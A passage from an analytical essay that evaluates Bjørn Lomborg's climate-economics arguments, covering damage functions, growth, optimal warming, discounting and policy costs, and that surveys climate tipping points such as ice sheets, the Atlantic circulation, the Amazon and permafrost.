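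Some economists think it is pointless to argue over the right percentage for high levels of warming. Robert Pindyck of MIT argues that damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that a modeller can choose one to produce almost any result. Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of climate economics in 2006, objects that the models leave out the largest risks, such as mass migration and the conflicts that could follow.

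The mathematics shows why they are worried. Suppose we add a small extra term to Lomborg's formula:

D = 0.00227 × T² + 0.00001 × T⁶

At today's level of warming, nobody could tell the two formulas apart, but they soon diverge:

| Warming | Loss with Lomborg's formula | Loss with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4°C | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 3°C | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 4°C | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| 6°C | 8% | 55% |

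The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed a curve of this type. Tol tested similar curves and found that the published estimates do not support a steep rise in damage. This is weak evidence, because the researchers behind most of those estimates also had no observations of a world 4°C warmer.

The formula Lomborg uses also gives absurd results at very high temperatures. At 12°C of warming, when most of the places where people now live could become too hot to survive in, it puts the loss at only a third of output. The loss does not reach all of output until 21°C. Nordhaus did not intend the formula for such temperatures, but nothing in it shows where it stops working.

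*Recalibrating climate risk* reports that curves which take account of experts' views imply losses of 43–88% at 3–4°C. These numbers also depend on judgement, and other experts give lower ones. In the three surveys about 3°C that Tol includes, the central answers ranged from 3.6% to 9.2%. Because there are no data from a much hotter world, the result depends largely on which experts are chosen.

Defenders of damage functions reply that governments have to decide now how high to build a dike or set a carbon tax, and any decision implies some view of the damage. They argue that a formula at least opens that view to criticism. Tol adds that those who expect far larger losses must believe that forty years of research missed the most important effects. He also points out that there are now ten times as many studies of warming above 3.2°C as there were at the time of his previous review.

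This is a good defence for warming of 2–3°C, the range that most of the studies cover and where the world now seems most likely to end up by 2100. It is much weaker above 4°C. Researchers tend to study effects they can measure and price, and a breakdown of trade or government is hard to measure or price, so forty years of work could well have missed it. Lomborg infers from a loss of 3% that climate change is no existential threat, but an average loss can't rule out an extreme one, even if the average is exactly right.

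### The highest estimates and the end of civilisation

The large estimates sound apocalyptic partly because readers compare them with the present. If output per person would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be 4.4 times today's level after 75 years. The table takes each loss from that figure:

| Estimate for 2100 | Loss | Output per person (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lomborg, at 4°C | 3.6% | 4.3 |
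| Burke and colleagues, very high emissions | 23% | 3.4 |
| Neal and colleagues, middle model, very high emissions | 40% | 2.6 |
| Bilal and Känzig, at 3°C | 53% | 2.1 |
| Bilal and Känzig, upper end of the range | 77% | 1.0 |
| Neal and colleagues, highest model, very high emissions | 86% | 0.6 |

Only the last estimate would leave people poorer than they are now, with roughly the average income of the 1990s. It is also the least credible, because it combines a retired emissions scenario with the assumption that heat slows growth forever. Bilal and Känzig's 53% loss is the highest credible central estimate, and it would still leave the world about twice as rich as it is today. Even the lower end of their range would be a disaster, which they compare to a permanent Great Depression. But the Depression did not end civilisation, and neither would incomes half as high as they could have been.

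The comparison with today depends on the 2% growth, which assumes that the world avoids other disasters. A global average of twice today's income could also hide countries that had become far poorer or had ceased to function. Bilal and Känzig's records go back to 1860 and include the Depression and two world wars, but they contain no worldwide collapse, so fitting a curve to them cannot show how likely one is.

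## Weighing warming against growth and the cost of policy

Lomborg's case depends on economic growth at least as much as on his estimate of climate damage. He expects people in 2100 to be several times richer than they are now, so a loss of a few percent would hardly matter. He also argues that steep cuts in emissions would cost far more than the warming they prevent. His argument about growth holds up fairly well for average incomes, but his argument about policy depends on figures that Nordhaus, whose model he uses, and other economists have since revised.

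### From 450 to 434

Lomborg sets average welfare today at 100. In a middle-of-the-road scenario called SSP2, welfare reaches 450 by 2100 if climate change does no damage. Subtracting the 3.6% loss he expects at about 4°C gives:

450 × (1 − 0.036) = 434

If incomes grow by 2% a year, warming would delay people from reaching 450% of today's income by about two years. Climate damage would have to reduce output by 78% to leave them no richer than they are now.

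Lomborg uses "welfare" to mean economic output per person. He accepts that this measure counts locks and ambulances but not the joy of children's play. He defends it because richer countries have longer lives, fewer child deaths and better schools, and because income predicted life satisfaction better than five of six broader measures. This is a reasonable defence for poor countries, where extra income pays for clean water and vaccines. But an extra dollar benefits someone already rich less, so people with 4.5 times the income will probably not be 4.5 times as well off.

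His growth forecast is reasonable. In a survey he cites, the median expert expected income per person to grow by 2.03% a year from 2010 to 2100, which would make people about six times as rich. The updated scenarios assume 10–25% less income per person, which would lower his 450 to about 340–405. Damage would then have to reach 70–75%, rather than 78%, to cancel the growth, so the argument barely changes.

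### The fossil-fuelled future and the sustainable one

SSP2 is one of five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, storylines about how population, education, technology and politics might develop. Lomborg compares the two richest, the "sustainable" SSP1 and the "fossil-fuelled" SSP5:

| Projection for 2100 | SSP1 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | 3.2°C | 4.9°C |
| World income per person without climate damage (2020 = 1) | 6.0 | 10.4 |
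| Climate damage | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| World income per person after damage (2020 = 1) | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| Climate damage in Africa | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| African income per person after damage (2020 = 1) | 19 | 30 |

He concludes that SSP5 is the better world to aim for. By his estimate, the average person in the developing world would be $48,000 a year better off there in 2100, even after climate damage. He also expects the extra wealth to prevent more than 80 million early deaths this century. For 2100 alone, he assumes that people spend a tenth of their extra income, or $43 trillion, on health and safety, and that preventing one death costs $13 million. That would prevent 3.3 million deaths that year.

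SSP5 would still be richer than SSP1 if climate damage were about four times as high as in the table. If the loss were 9% of output at 3°C and rose with the square of the temperature increase, world income per person would be 5.4 times today's level in SSP1 and 7.9 times in SSP5.

But the income gap between the two storylines doesn't show that climate policy makes people poorer, because neither includes new climate policy. The researchers who wrote SSP5 assumed that competitive markets, innovation and investment in people would make incomes grow faster. Governments could pursue all of these while building nuclear plants or solar farms. Such growth would need fossil fuels only if clean energy stayed expensive, and scenario designers now consider emissions as high as SSP5's implausible.

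Lomborg uses the storylines better when he discusses the two poorest, in which countries become hostile to one another or very unequal. On average, those worlds would have over 400 million more poor people each year than SSP5. Peace, trade and schooling affect the number of people in poverty much more than the difference in climate damage between SSP1 and SSP5 does.

### What the growth argument takes for granted

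DICE, the model behind Lomborg's totals, calculates output in three steps:

output = what the economy could produce × (1 − climate damage) × (1 − cost of climate policy)

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) explain in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* that the model takes forecasts of population and technology as inputs. In the model, climate damage slows growth slightly by leaving people with less to invest, but it can't stop technology from improving. The model also can't represent a drought that leads to a war or a flood that bankrupts a state. The 434 figure therefore can't be evidence that growth would survive severe climate change, because Lomborg's method assumes it would.

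The average also doesn't show how the people most at risk would fare. Lomborg answers that poor countries will grow fastest. In SSP2, income per person rises sixfold outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2.5-fold inside it. But by his own figures, incomes rose 25-fold in the rich world between 1820 and 2016 and only 13.5-fold elsewhere. China and India have been catching up for decades, but some countries have not. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Shellenberger's example of real misery, is poorer per person than it was at independence in 1960. If a country like that fails to grow and loses 10% of its income to climate change, its people will be poorer than they are today.

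Money may also be a poor substitute for nature. DICE treats everything people value as a single good, so enough extra cars and clothes can fully make up for a dead coral reef. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge this simplification. Lomborg points out that richer countries tend to look after their environment better. That is true of rivers and city air, which governments can clean up, but wealth can't bring back an extinct species.

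These objections show that Lomborg's calculation compares two futures in which growth continues, and doesn't account for the chance that growth stops. They don't make it likely that the average person in 2100 will be poorer than today.

### The cheapest level of warming

Lomborg argues that governments should aim for the temperature at which the combined cost of warming and of preventing it is lowest. He ran the 2016 version of DICE with a single worldwide carbon tax that rises over time, and added up the costs over five centuries, discounting later ones.

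Nordhaus had found the lowest total at 3.5°C of warming in 2100. Lomborg thinks real governments will spend at least twice as much as a perfect global tax would cost, so he doubled the cost of policy, and the optimum rose to 3.75°C. The table gives the results in trillions of dollars:

| Warming in 2100 | Climate damage | Damage plus policy, at Nordhaus's policy costs | Damage plus policy, with policy costs doubled |
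|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1°C (no new policy) | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 3.75°C | 104 | – | 122 |
| 3.5°C | 87 | 108 | – |
| 3°C | 67 | 117 | 166 |
| 2.15°C | 40 | 218 | 391 |

Doing nothing costs $140 trillion, or 3% of all future output. Limiting warming to 2.15°C, about the lowest level the model can reach, costs $391 trillion, or 8.4%. Of that, $173 trillion comes from doubling Nordhaus's policy costs, which also turns a 3°C limit from a good policy into a bad one. Even without the doubling, a 2.15°C limit costs more than doing nothing.

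To justify the doubling, Lomborg cites an estimate that the European Union's policies for 2020 cost 100–125% more than necessary, and a similar finding about American rules on renewable electricity. Bob Ward, who handles policy and communications at a climate research institute at the LSE, reviewed Lomborg's book *False Alarm* in *A closer examination of the fantastical numbers in Bjorn Lomborg’s new book* (2020). He objects that the European figure came from models, not actual spending, and that the economists who ran them called their results ballpark estimates. They had expected a carbon price of €36–72 a tonne, but by the time of the review it had never exceeded €30. Brigitte Knopf, whose estimates for 2050 Lomborg also doubled, told Ward that the doubling was "clearly not appropriate".

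The low carbon price is weaker evidence than Ward suggests, because the recession after 2008 also cut emissions, and governments paid for wind and solar power through separate subsidies. Lomborg has a point about waste, and Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call a perfectly coordinated world policy unrealistic. But his correction accounts only for inefficient governments and ignores the chance that clean technology turns out cheaper than expected, so it can only raise the estimated cost.

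Ward also complains that Lomborg attacks subsidies for renewables, $141 billion a year by his figure, but ignores more than $300 billion for fossil fuels. This is unfair, since Lomborg's 2020 article calls for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies. Ward's complaint about air pollution is much stronger. Burning less coal and oil limits warming and also prevents deaths from dirty air, and DICE leaves out the second benefit. Lomborg can hardly call that benefit small, because he writes that indoor and outdoor air pollution kills almost 5 million people a year, far more than climate change does.

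### Discounting

Most climate damage comes long after the spending that would prevent it, so the totals depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits. They give two main reasons for discounting. Money invested today earns a return, and later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The formula is:

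present value = future damage ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Lomborg's calculations use a discount rate of about 4.4% that slowly declines. At a constant 4.4%, damage of $1 trillion a hundred years from now has a present value of $13.5 billion. At 2%, it is $138 billion, about ten times as much. Spending $50 billion today to prevent that damage would therefore be worthwhile at 2% but not at 4.4%.

Barrage and Nordhaus start from a similar discount rate of 4.5%. They take a 2% return on safe investments and add half of the 5-point premium that investors earn on risky ones, because they assume that cutting emissions is about half as risky as an ordinary investment. Their estimate of the social cost of carbon for a tonne emitted in 2020 rises from $32 at a discount rate of 5% to $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%.

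Part of this dispute is about ethics, so better data can't settle it. Some economists give less weight to people's welfare simply because they will live later, while others find that indefensible. The expectation that later generations will be richer also fails in the worst cases. If climate change wrecked the economy, the survivors could be poorer than we are, and a dollar would matter more to them than to us.

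### The Paris Agreement and net zero

Lomborg estimates that a dollar spent on the Paris Agreement brings 11 cents of benefit. He starts from models of what the pledges of the United States, the European Union, China and Mexico would cost in 2030. He adds a share for other countries to reach $945 billion a year, then doubles this to $1,890 billion. The UN's highest estimate of the resulting cut in emissions is 7.5 billion tonnes a year, so each tonne avoided costs $252. Lomborg compares this with $28.80 a tonne, the average of six estimates of the social cost of carbon.

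He uses the UN's highest estimate, which helps the case for the agreement, but his figure for the social cost of carbon now looks low. The table repeats his division with two figures from Barrage and Nordhaus. The $109 a tonne comes from the lowest of the cost estimates he considers.

| Benefit of avoiding one tonne | Return per dollar if a tonne costs $252 | Return per dollar if a tonne costs $109 |
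|---|---|---|
| $28.80 (Lomborg's average) | 11 cents | 26 cents |
| $78 (Barrage and Nordhaus, for 2025) | 31 cents | 72 cents |
| $207 (the same model at a 2% discount rate) | 82 cents | $1.90 |

The pledges still look like poor value in most of these cases, but they look worth the cost in others, and Lomborg's 11 cents is at the bottom of the range.

He also argues that the agreement will lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03–0.04°C. He counts only the cuts promised up to 2030, and compares anyone who expects more to a dieter who eats one salad and claims success for decades to come. Ward answers that the agreement commits countries to keeping warming well below 2°C and requires them to make further pledges. Lomborg's *Response to Bob Ward*, which replies to a similar criticism of an earlier paper, uses the heading "Activism Dressed Up as Science". Lomborg's 0.04°C is a fair estimate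 for the first pledges alone, but a poor one for a treaty designed to produce more pledges. The dispute doesn't affect the 11-cent figure, which compares costs and benefits per tonne in 2030.

Lomborg estimates that reaching net zero by 2050, so that people add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove, would cost $2,000 trillion over the century without discounting. Each dollar spent would return 17 cents. An earlier newspaper article by Lomborg put the cost at $27 trillion a year. Ward noticed that this figure appears in neither of the two papers the article cited, and suggested that Lomborg had made it up. But $27 trillion a year for 75 years is about $2,000 trillion, and a note in Lomborg's essay explains that he converted the papers' percentages into dollars.

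The 17-cent figure has a different weakness, which is that it compares costs and benefits only within this century, although carbon dioxide kept out of the air in 2080 would prevent warming for centuries afterwards. One of Lomborg's two sources also comes from Tol, and Ward found mistakes in the collection of damage estimates behind it. For example, Tol attributes six estimates to a study that contains only two. Ward goes too far in calling the whole analysis invalid, because he doesn't show how much correcting the mistakes would change the result.

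### Newer estimates of the optimum

Three months after Lomborg's article appeared, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues found in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020) that limiting warming to about 2°C could be optimal in DICE itself. According to the Potsdam Institute's *An Economic Case for the UN Climate Targets* (2020), the researchers updated how the model handles the carbon cycle and temperature response, and used a higher estimate of climate damage. They also allowed for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

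Hänsel and colleagues then replaced Nordhaus's discounting with the recommendations of more than 170 experts. They found that a path consistent with 2°C was optimal under about three-quarters of the experts' views, and one consistent with 1.5°C under about a third. These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities that either target is right.

Nordhaus has also lowered his estimate of the optimal amount of warming. The 2023 version of DICE, which nearly doubles the estimated damage from climate change, puts it at 2.6°C in 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that this path is worth $120 trillion more than current policy, compared with $107 trillion more for a 2°C limit and $85 trillion more for an extended version of the Paris Agreement. Lomborg had used Nordhaus's older model to argue that aiming for 2°C would leave the world over $250 trillion worse off.

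Barrage and Nordhaus probably overstate these gains. Their current-policy path reaches 3.6°C, well above newer projections, so they credit further policy with preventing warming that is no longer likely. They also assume that every country charges the same carbon price, which Lomborg doubts will happen. In their model, the strictest target, 1.5°C, can't be met without an economic collapse or an implausibly fast cut in emissions, so their results support Lomborg's opposition to it.

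Other economists get a wide range of answers:

- Van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta, in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, put damage at 10–12% of output for 3°C and find an optimum below 2°C. Each dollar spent on policy returns $1.50–3.90.
- *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* reports an optimum of about 2°C from a still older version of DICE, combined with the damage estimates of Burke and colleagues.
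- *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* shows that the optimum can be anywhere from 1.1°C to 3.5°C, depending on the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions.

Lomborg's 3.75°C is above even that last range. An optimum of about 2–2.6°C fits the evidence better, though someone who uses a high discount rate and has little trust in governments can still defend a figure nearer 3°C.

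### A world already cooler than the optimum

If policies stay as they were in 2025, warming will reach about 2.9°C in 2100, almost a degree below Lomborg's optimum of 3.75°C. Taken literally, his result would mean that governments should undo some of their climate policies. He doesn't draw that conclusion and still wants a carbon tax, but he repeated the figure in 2024.

His model starts from 4.1°C, and he estimates that policies to bring this down to 3°C would cost almost $100 trillion. But typical scenarios without new climate policy reach only about 3.5°C, so roughly half of the fall from 4.1°C to 2.9°C needed no climate policy. Cheaper clean energy made much of the rest easier. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have both become around 90% cheaper since 2010. In *Putting the COP into collapse*, an opinion piece in The Ecologist, Meadway (2026) says that solar and wind power with backup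 are now the cheapest way to produce electricity.

A lower warming baseline reduces both of Lomborg's main totals. By his own figures, 3°C of warming would cause $67 trillion in climate damage, less than half of the $140 trillion he gives for doing nothing. Limiting warming to 2°C must also cost much less than he calculated, because there is less warming to avoid and clean energy is cheaper. Cheaper clean energy also lowers the optimal level of warming, since it makes further emissions cuts worthwhile.

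Cheap solar power has made the first cuts in emissions much cheaper, but the last ones may still be very expensive. Lomborg points out that electricity provides only about a fifth of the world's energy, and that people use far more for heating, transport and industry. He also notes that in January 2023 the United States had enough batteries to store less than four minutes of its average electricity use. American battery capacity has more than tripled since then, but it would still last only minutes. Emissions from steel, cement and long flights also remain hard to cut. Barrage and Nordhaus put the cost of eliminating the last tonne of emissions in 2050 at $515.

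### What the three would do instead

Lomborg's first choice is more research into green energy. Rich countries spent almost 8 cents of every $100 of output on it in 1980 and now spend less than 4. He would raise total spending to $100 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the world spent on existing green technology in 2022, and he expects $11 of benefit per dollar. If clean energy became cheaper than fossil fuels, every country would switch without a treaty. This is a good argument for more research, but the $11 figure is a guess about inventions nobody has made yet.

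On Nordhaus's 3.5°C path, Lomborg's carbon tax reaches $150 a tonne in about fifty years and halves emissions compared with no policy. He also wants governments to build flood defences and study geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. For example, ships could spray seawater to brighten clouds over the ocean, which he says would cost less than $9 billion and prevent most of this century's warming. He acknowledges the danger that one small country or billionaire could do this alone.

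Above all, Lomborg wants poor countries to become richer, because wealth protects people from heat and floods. He calculates that a dollar spent on feeding small children brings $45 of benefits, and a dollar spent on contraception $120. These would be excellent investments even if the climate weren't changing. They compete with climate policy only if the money comes from the same budget, and governments that cancel a wind farm don't usually spend the savings on nutrition or contraception in poor countries.

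Shellenberger puts nuclear power first, because it produces steady electricity on little land. Lomborg says today's reactors cost much more than fossil fuels and wants research into cheaper ones. Koonin is the least committed to any programme, but in *Unsettled* he discusses adaptation and geoengineering as alternatives if the world fails to cut emissions. All three would let poor countries go on using fossil fuels while they develop.

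### Whether fear produces bad policy

All three also argue that fear of catastrophe leads to bad decisions. Lomborg writes that it creates demands for "unrealistically rapid solutions" and pushes leaders into promises they can't keep. Some climate policies do cost a lot and achieve little, including some biofuel subsidies.

Fear may have made some climate policies worse, but it has not driven the world to spend too much overall, because climate policy as a whole is less strict than the economists' optimum. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the policies of all countries together are equivalent to a carbon price of about $6 a tonne, while their optimum for 2025 is $59. Lomborg himself says that most voters worry about climate change but are unwilling to pay much to limit it.

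### Lomborg's response to COP31

Callari (2026) reports in *The Six Biggest Takeaways From COP31* that the November 2026 talks failed because of clashes over climate finance and the phase-out of fossil fuels. Meadway reports that about 130 of the 196 parties wanted to keep an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers refused.

Lomborg called the collapse "a fantastic thing for the world". Hartung (2026) reports in the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Lomborg jubler over klima-kollaps*, "Lomborg cheers climate collapse") that Lomborg said 31 summits had achieved nothing while the world burned more fossil fuel, so this was perhaps a more honest result. He argued that no negotiation can succeed if everyone has to agree to something that harms them. He wants countries to put the effort into green energy research and helping poor people protect themselves.

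Lomborg's explanation of why the talks fail is plausible, and Meadway, who wants faster action on climate change, also thinks cheap technology is cutting emissions whatever the diplomats decide. But a failed summit doesn't fund research. Lomborg himself writes that countries promised in Paris in 2015 to double their spending on green research by 2020 and fell far short. Failed talks could also hurt the adaptation he favours, since poor countries need outside money for much of it.

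### Cost-benefit sums and survival

Lomborg calls a 2°C target "a devastating policy for the world", but the $391 trillion combined cost of climate damage and policy is 8.4% of future output. He expects people to be 4.5 times as rich as today, and losing 8.4% would still leave them 4.1 times as rich, so both sides of this dispute are arguing about how much richer people will become. If losing 3% to climate change is no threat to civilisation, neither is losing 8.4% to a mixture of climate change and bad policy.

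The totals are also a poor guide to the worst cases. In Lomborg's run without new policy, warming passes 4.1°C and peaks at 7.2°C in the 24th century, hot enough to make some regions uninhabitable. His damage formula gives a loss of only about 12% at that temperature. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that even their updated formula is not suitable above 4°C. Discounting then reduces any losses in the 24th century to almost nothing in the total.

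A cost-benefit model can still help show what extra safety would cost. Barrage and Nordhaus treat a 2°C limit as a precaution, and in their model it leaves the world $12 trillion worse off than their optimum of 2.6°C. That is only 0.2% of the present value of all future consumption, a low price for insurance against a disaster the model leaves out. The price would be higher if governments cut emissions as wastefully as Lomborg expects, and whether it is worth paying depends on how likely that disaster is.

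## Tipping points and worst-case damage

Lomborg's totals can't show how likely a disaster is, because they are averages. A certain loss of 3.6% of output has about the same average as a gamble with a 99% chance of losing 2.6% and a 1% chance of losing everything:

0.99 × 2.6% + 0.01 × 100% = 3.6%

Civilisation would easily survive the certain loss, but the gamble has a 1 in 100 chance of ending it. Anyone who cites the 3.6% as evidence that climate change is not an existential threat therefore has to show that the figure doesn't reflect a gamble of this kind.

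### Catastrophes in the economic models

Lomborg answers that the models already include catastrophes. One of them, PAGE, allows for a sudden loss of 15% of output from events such as the break-up of Greenland's ice sheet or a failure of the monsoon. The loss becomes possible at 3°C of warming and grows likelier as the temperature rises. At 4°C it adds 0.71% of output to the average damage, which implies a probability of about 5%:

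0.71% ÷ 15% = 4.7%

He adds that DICE draws on Nordhaus's 1994 survey of experts about catastrophic outcomes, and that FUND covers catastrophes through extreme values of its inputs.

Lomborg also argues that particular catastrophes would cost little. Nordhaus estimated in 2019 that the disintegration of Greenland's ice sheet would cost $91 billion in 2100, or 0.012% of world output, rising to 1.3% in the year 3000. Another study put the cost of losing all ocean fisheries and coral reef tourism to acidification at 0.0075% of output in 2200. Lomborg calculates that Nordhaus's allowance for omitted harms, 0.77% of output at 4.1°C of warming, would cover a hundred losses the size of the fisheries and reef loss.

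This shows that economists haven't forgotten about catastrophes, but it doesn't show that ruin is unlikely. The 15% loss in PAGE is an assumption, and it is roughly how much world output fell in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression. We can't infer the chance of losing 80% from a 5% chance of losing 15%. The Greenland figure for 2100 is tiny mainly because very little of the ice would have melted by then.

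### What makes a tipping point

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, define a tipping point as a level of warming beyond which change in part of the climate system keeps itself going. It depends on feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. If each unit of change causes a further f units, then:

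total change = first change ÷ (1 − f)

When f is 0.5, feedback doubles the original change. When f reaches 1, the formula has no finite answer, and the change continues until something else stops it. Most feedbacks in the climate stay below 1. For example, melting sea ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight, but open water also loses heat faster. Arctic summer ice therefore shrinks in step with warming and would probably stop shrinking if the warming stopped.

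Passing a tipping point can start a change that takes thousands of years. The table gives estimates by Armstrong McKay and co-authors, with the ranges for Greenland and the Amazon updated using the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*.

| System | Threshold, with range (°C of warming) | Time to play out, with range (years) | Effect on global temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
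| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.4) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | +0.13 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1–3) | 2,000 (500–13,000) | +0.05 |
| Sinking of water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8 (1.1–3.8) | 10 (5–50) | −0.5 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 (1.4–8) | 50 (15–300) | −0.5 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (1.5–6) | 100 (50–200) | +0.1 to +0.2 |
| Permafrost, rapid collapse | 4 (3–6) | 50 (10–300) | +0.2 to +0.4 |

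Current policies would bring 2.9°C of warming by 2100, which is above the central estimates of the thresholds for both ice sheets. Several of the threshold estimates are very uncertain, and Armstrong McKay and co-authors have low confidence in those for the Atlantic circulation, the Amazon and permafrost.

### The ice sheets

Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. As the surface melts, it sinks to a lower altitude, where the air is warmer and melts it faster. Once the ice sheet has lost enough height, the melting continues even if the planet stops warming.

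Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, simulated the process in a climate model that includes a changing ice sheet, raising the global temperature by 0.2°C a decade. By the time warming reached 6°C, after about 300 years, Greenland had lost just over a fifth of its ice, enough to raise sea level by 1.5 metres. It kept losing ice after the warming stopped, and cooling the planet only slowed the loss.

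Melting ice in West Antarctica could raise sea level by another 3–5 metres. Most of the ice rests on ground far below sea level, which in many places slopes downwards inland. When warm seawater melts the edge of the ice, it retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. Armstrong McKay and co-authors reported in 2022 that the edge of the huge Thwaites glacier was about 30 km from an underwater ridge and retreating towards it at about 1 km a year. Studies disagree on whether part of West Antarctica has already passed its tipping point. The University of Exeter report suggests 0.5°C of warming as a cautious limit, well below the present level.

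The ice sheet could collapse faster if its floating ice shelves break up and leave cliffs so tall that they fall under their own weight. Scientists have not seen this happen in Antarctica, and a 2024 study using three ice-sheet models found West Antarctica less prone to it than earlier work had suggested. But researchers can't yet rule it out.

Even with the shortest times in the table, people would have centuries to respond. If Greenland's ice raised the sea by 7 metres over 1,000 years and West Antarctica's by 5 metres over 500, together they would add 17 mm a year, nearly four times the total rate in 2024. That is 1.7 metres a century, too fast for many coastal defences, but people would still have generations to move inland.

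Koonin doubts that the sea will rise rapidly, mainly because of the historical record. He writes that it is rising by about a foot (30 cm) a century, and that it's hard to believe "surging seas will drown the coasts any time soon". Yohe replied in Scientific American that Greenland's past is irrelevant to a decision about risk, and that ice sheets are losing mass six times faster than in the 1990s. Koonin is probably right about the next few decades, but people alive then could commit their descendants to several metres of sea-level rise long before it appeared in the record.

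### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, becomes denser, sinks around Greenland and returns south at depth. Warming, rain and meltwater make the northern water lighter, so less of it sinks. The current then brings less salt, which makes the northern water lighter still.

Recent studies disagree about how far the circulation will weaken. Under a scenario close to current policy, the models on average project a weakening of 32% by 2100, give or take 37 percentage points. Valentin Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to models that match observations of the Atlantic, which raised the estimate to 51% and narrowed the uncertainty to 8 points either way. According to Science News' *The outlook for a climate-regulating ocean current is…not good* (2026), the saltiness of the South Atlantic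 made the biggest difference to their result. A year earlier, David Bonan and colleagues used another method and projected a weakening of only 18–43% across all scenarios.

Armstrong McKay explains in climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) that Portmann's 51% is the expected weakening by 2100. Some journalists misread it as the chance of a collapse. Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at the Potsdam Institute, puts the chance of a shutdown at "more than 50%", but that is his personal judgement.

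*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) examined simulations that continue to 2300 or 2500. In all nine models with very high emissions, the deep circulation eventually shut down. It also shut down in every run where the flow had dropped below about 10 million cubic metres a second by 2100, compared with about 17 million today. Drijfhout and colleagues applied this threshold to models that stop in 2100 and estimated that 70% are heading for a shutdown with very high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These are shares of models, and nobody knows how well they match the real probabilities.

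Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from 34 models in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. After 90 years the circulation had weakened by 20–81% but had not stopped in any of them. Winds around Antarctica keep pulling deep water to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink somewhere else. The Atlantic circulation could stop only if enough water sank in the Pacific instead.

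Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Baker and co-authors use "collapse" for a circulation that drops to zero or reverses. Drijfhout and co-authors count a circulation as shut down when its deep flow has almost stopped, even if a shallow, wind-driven current remains. A circulation that lost 80% of its strength would not have collapsed by Baker's definition, but it would carry much less heat to northern Europe.

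Most of these models leave out meltwater from Greenland, so they may underestimate the danger, as Rahmstorf warns in a statement from PIK (2025). Guo and co-authors included the meltwater, and in their model the circulation weakened steadily. It did not fall to the level that others call a collapse until warming reached about 7°C, and it recovered when the planet cooled. This is good evidence that a very weak circulation need not be permanent. But it comes from a single model, and the IPCC suspects that climate models in general make the circulation too stable.

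Estimates of the threshold also vary. Armstrong McKay and co-authors put it at 4°C, but the online summary of Global Tipping Points' 2025 report, *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, gives about 2°C. Rahmstorf told Science News that the world might pass the tipping point as early as the 2040s. In the models, the circulation then takes another 50 to 100 years to wind down.

A shutdown would cool parts of the North Atlantic region by 4–10°C, although greenhouse warming would offset some of this. It would also weaken the monsoons in Africa and Asia, dry out the Sahel and warm the southern hemisphere. Water could stop sinking in the Labrador and Irminger Seas much sooner, within about a decade, and this could cool the North Atlantic by 2–3°C.

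The circulation switched abruptly several times during the last ice age, and humans survived with stone tools. That makes extinction from this cause very unlikely, but it is weak evidence that civilisation would survive, because those people had no cities or farms. This tipping point could do more damage within a human lifetime than any other known one.

### The Amazon and permafrost

The Amazon forest produces about a third of its own rain, because trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air. When trees die or people cut them down, less rain falls and fires spread more easily, which kills more trees. People have already cleared about 17% of the forest. A modelling study described in the University of Exeter report found that widespread dieback would begin at 3.7–4.0°C of warming without deforestation, but at 1.5–1.9°C if people cleared 22–28% of the forest.

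Losing 40% of the Amazon would release about 30 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly three years of fossil fuel emissions, but warm the planet by only about 0.1°C. The loss of species and of rain for South American farms would still be terrible.

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen all year. It holds about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, more than the atmosphere does, and microbes turn some of it into carbon dioxide and methane when the ground thaws. Many stories about a "methane bomb" are based on this process. The University of Exeter report finds that individual patches can tip, as when the ground slumps or a lake forms, but they do so at different temperatures, so total emissions rise gradually. Simulated emissions are 0.3–0.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, compared with about 10 billion from fossil fuels.

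Armstrong McKay and co-authors say permafrost could collapse faster at around 4°C of warming if microbes produced enough heat to thaw the soil around them. Even then, they estimate that the collapse would add 0.2–0.4°C.

### Putting a price on tipping points

*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), by Simon Dietz and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of tipping points. The study combined earlier research on eight tipping points in one model and found that together they raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a 10% chance that they more than double it. They reduced consumption by only about a further 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. Barrage and Nordhaus relied on this study when they added one percentage point for tipping points in the 2023 version of DICE.

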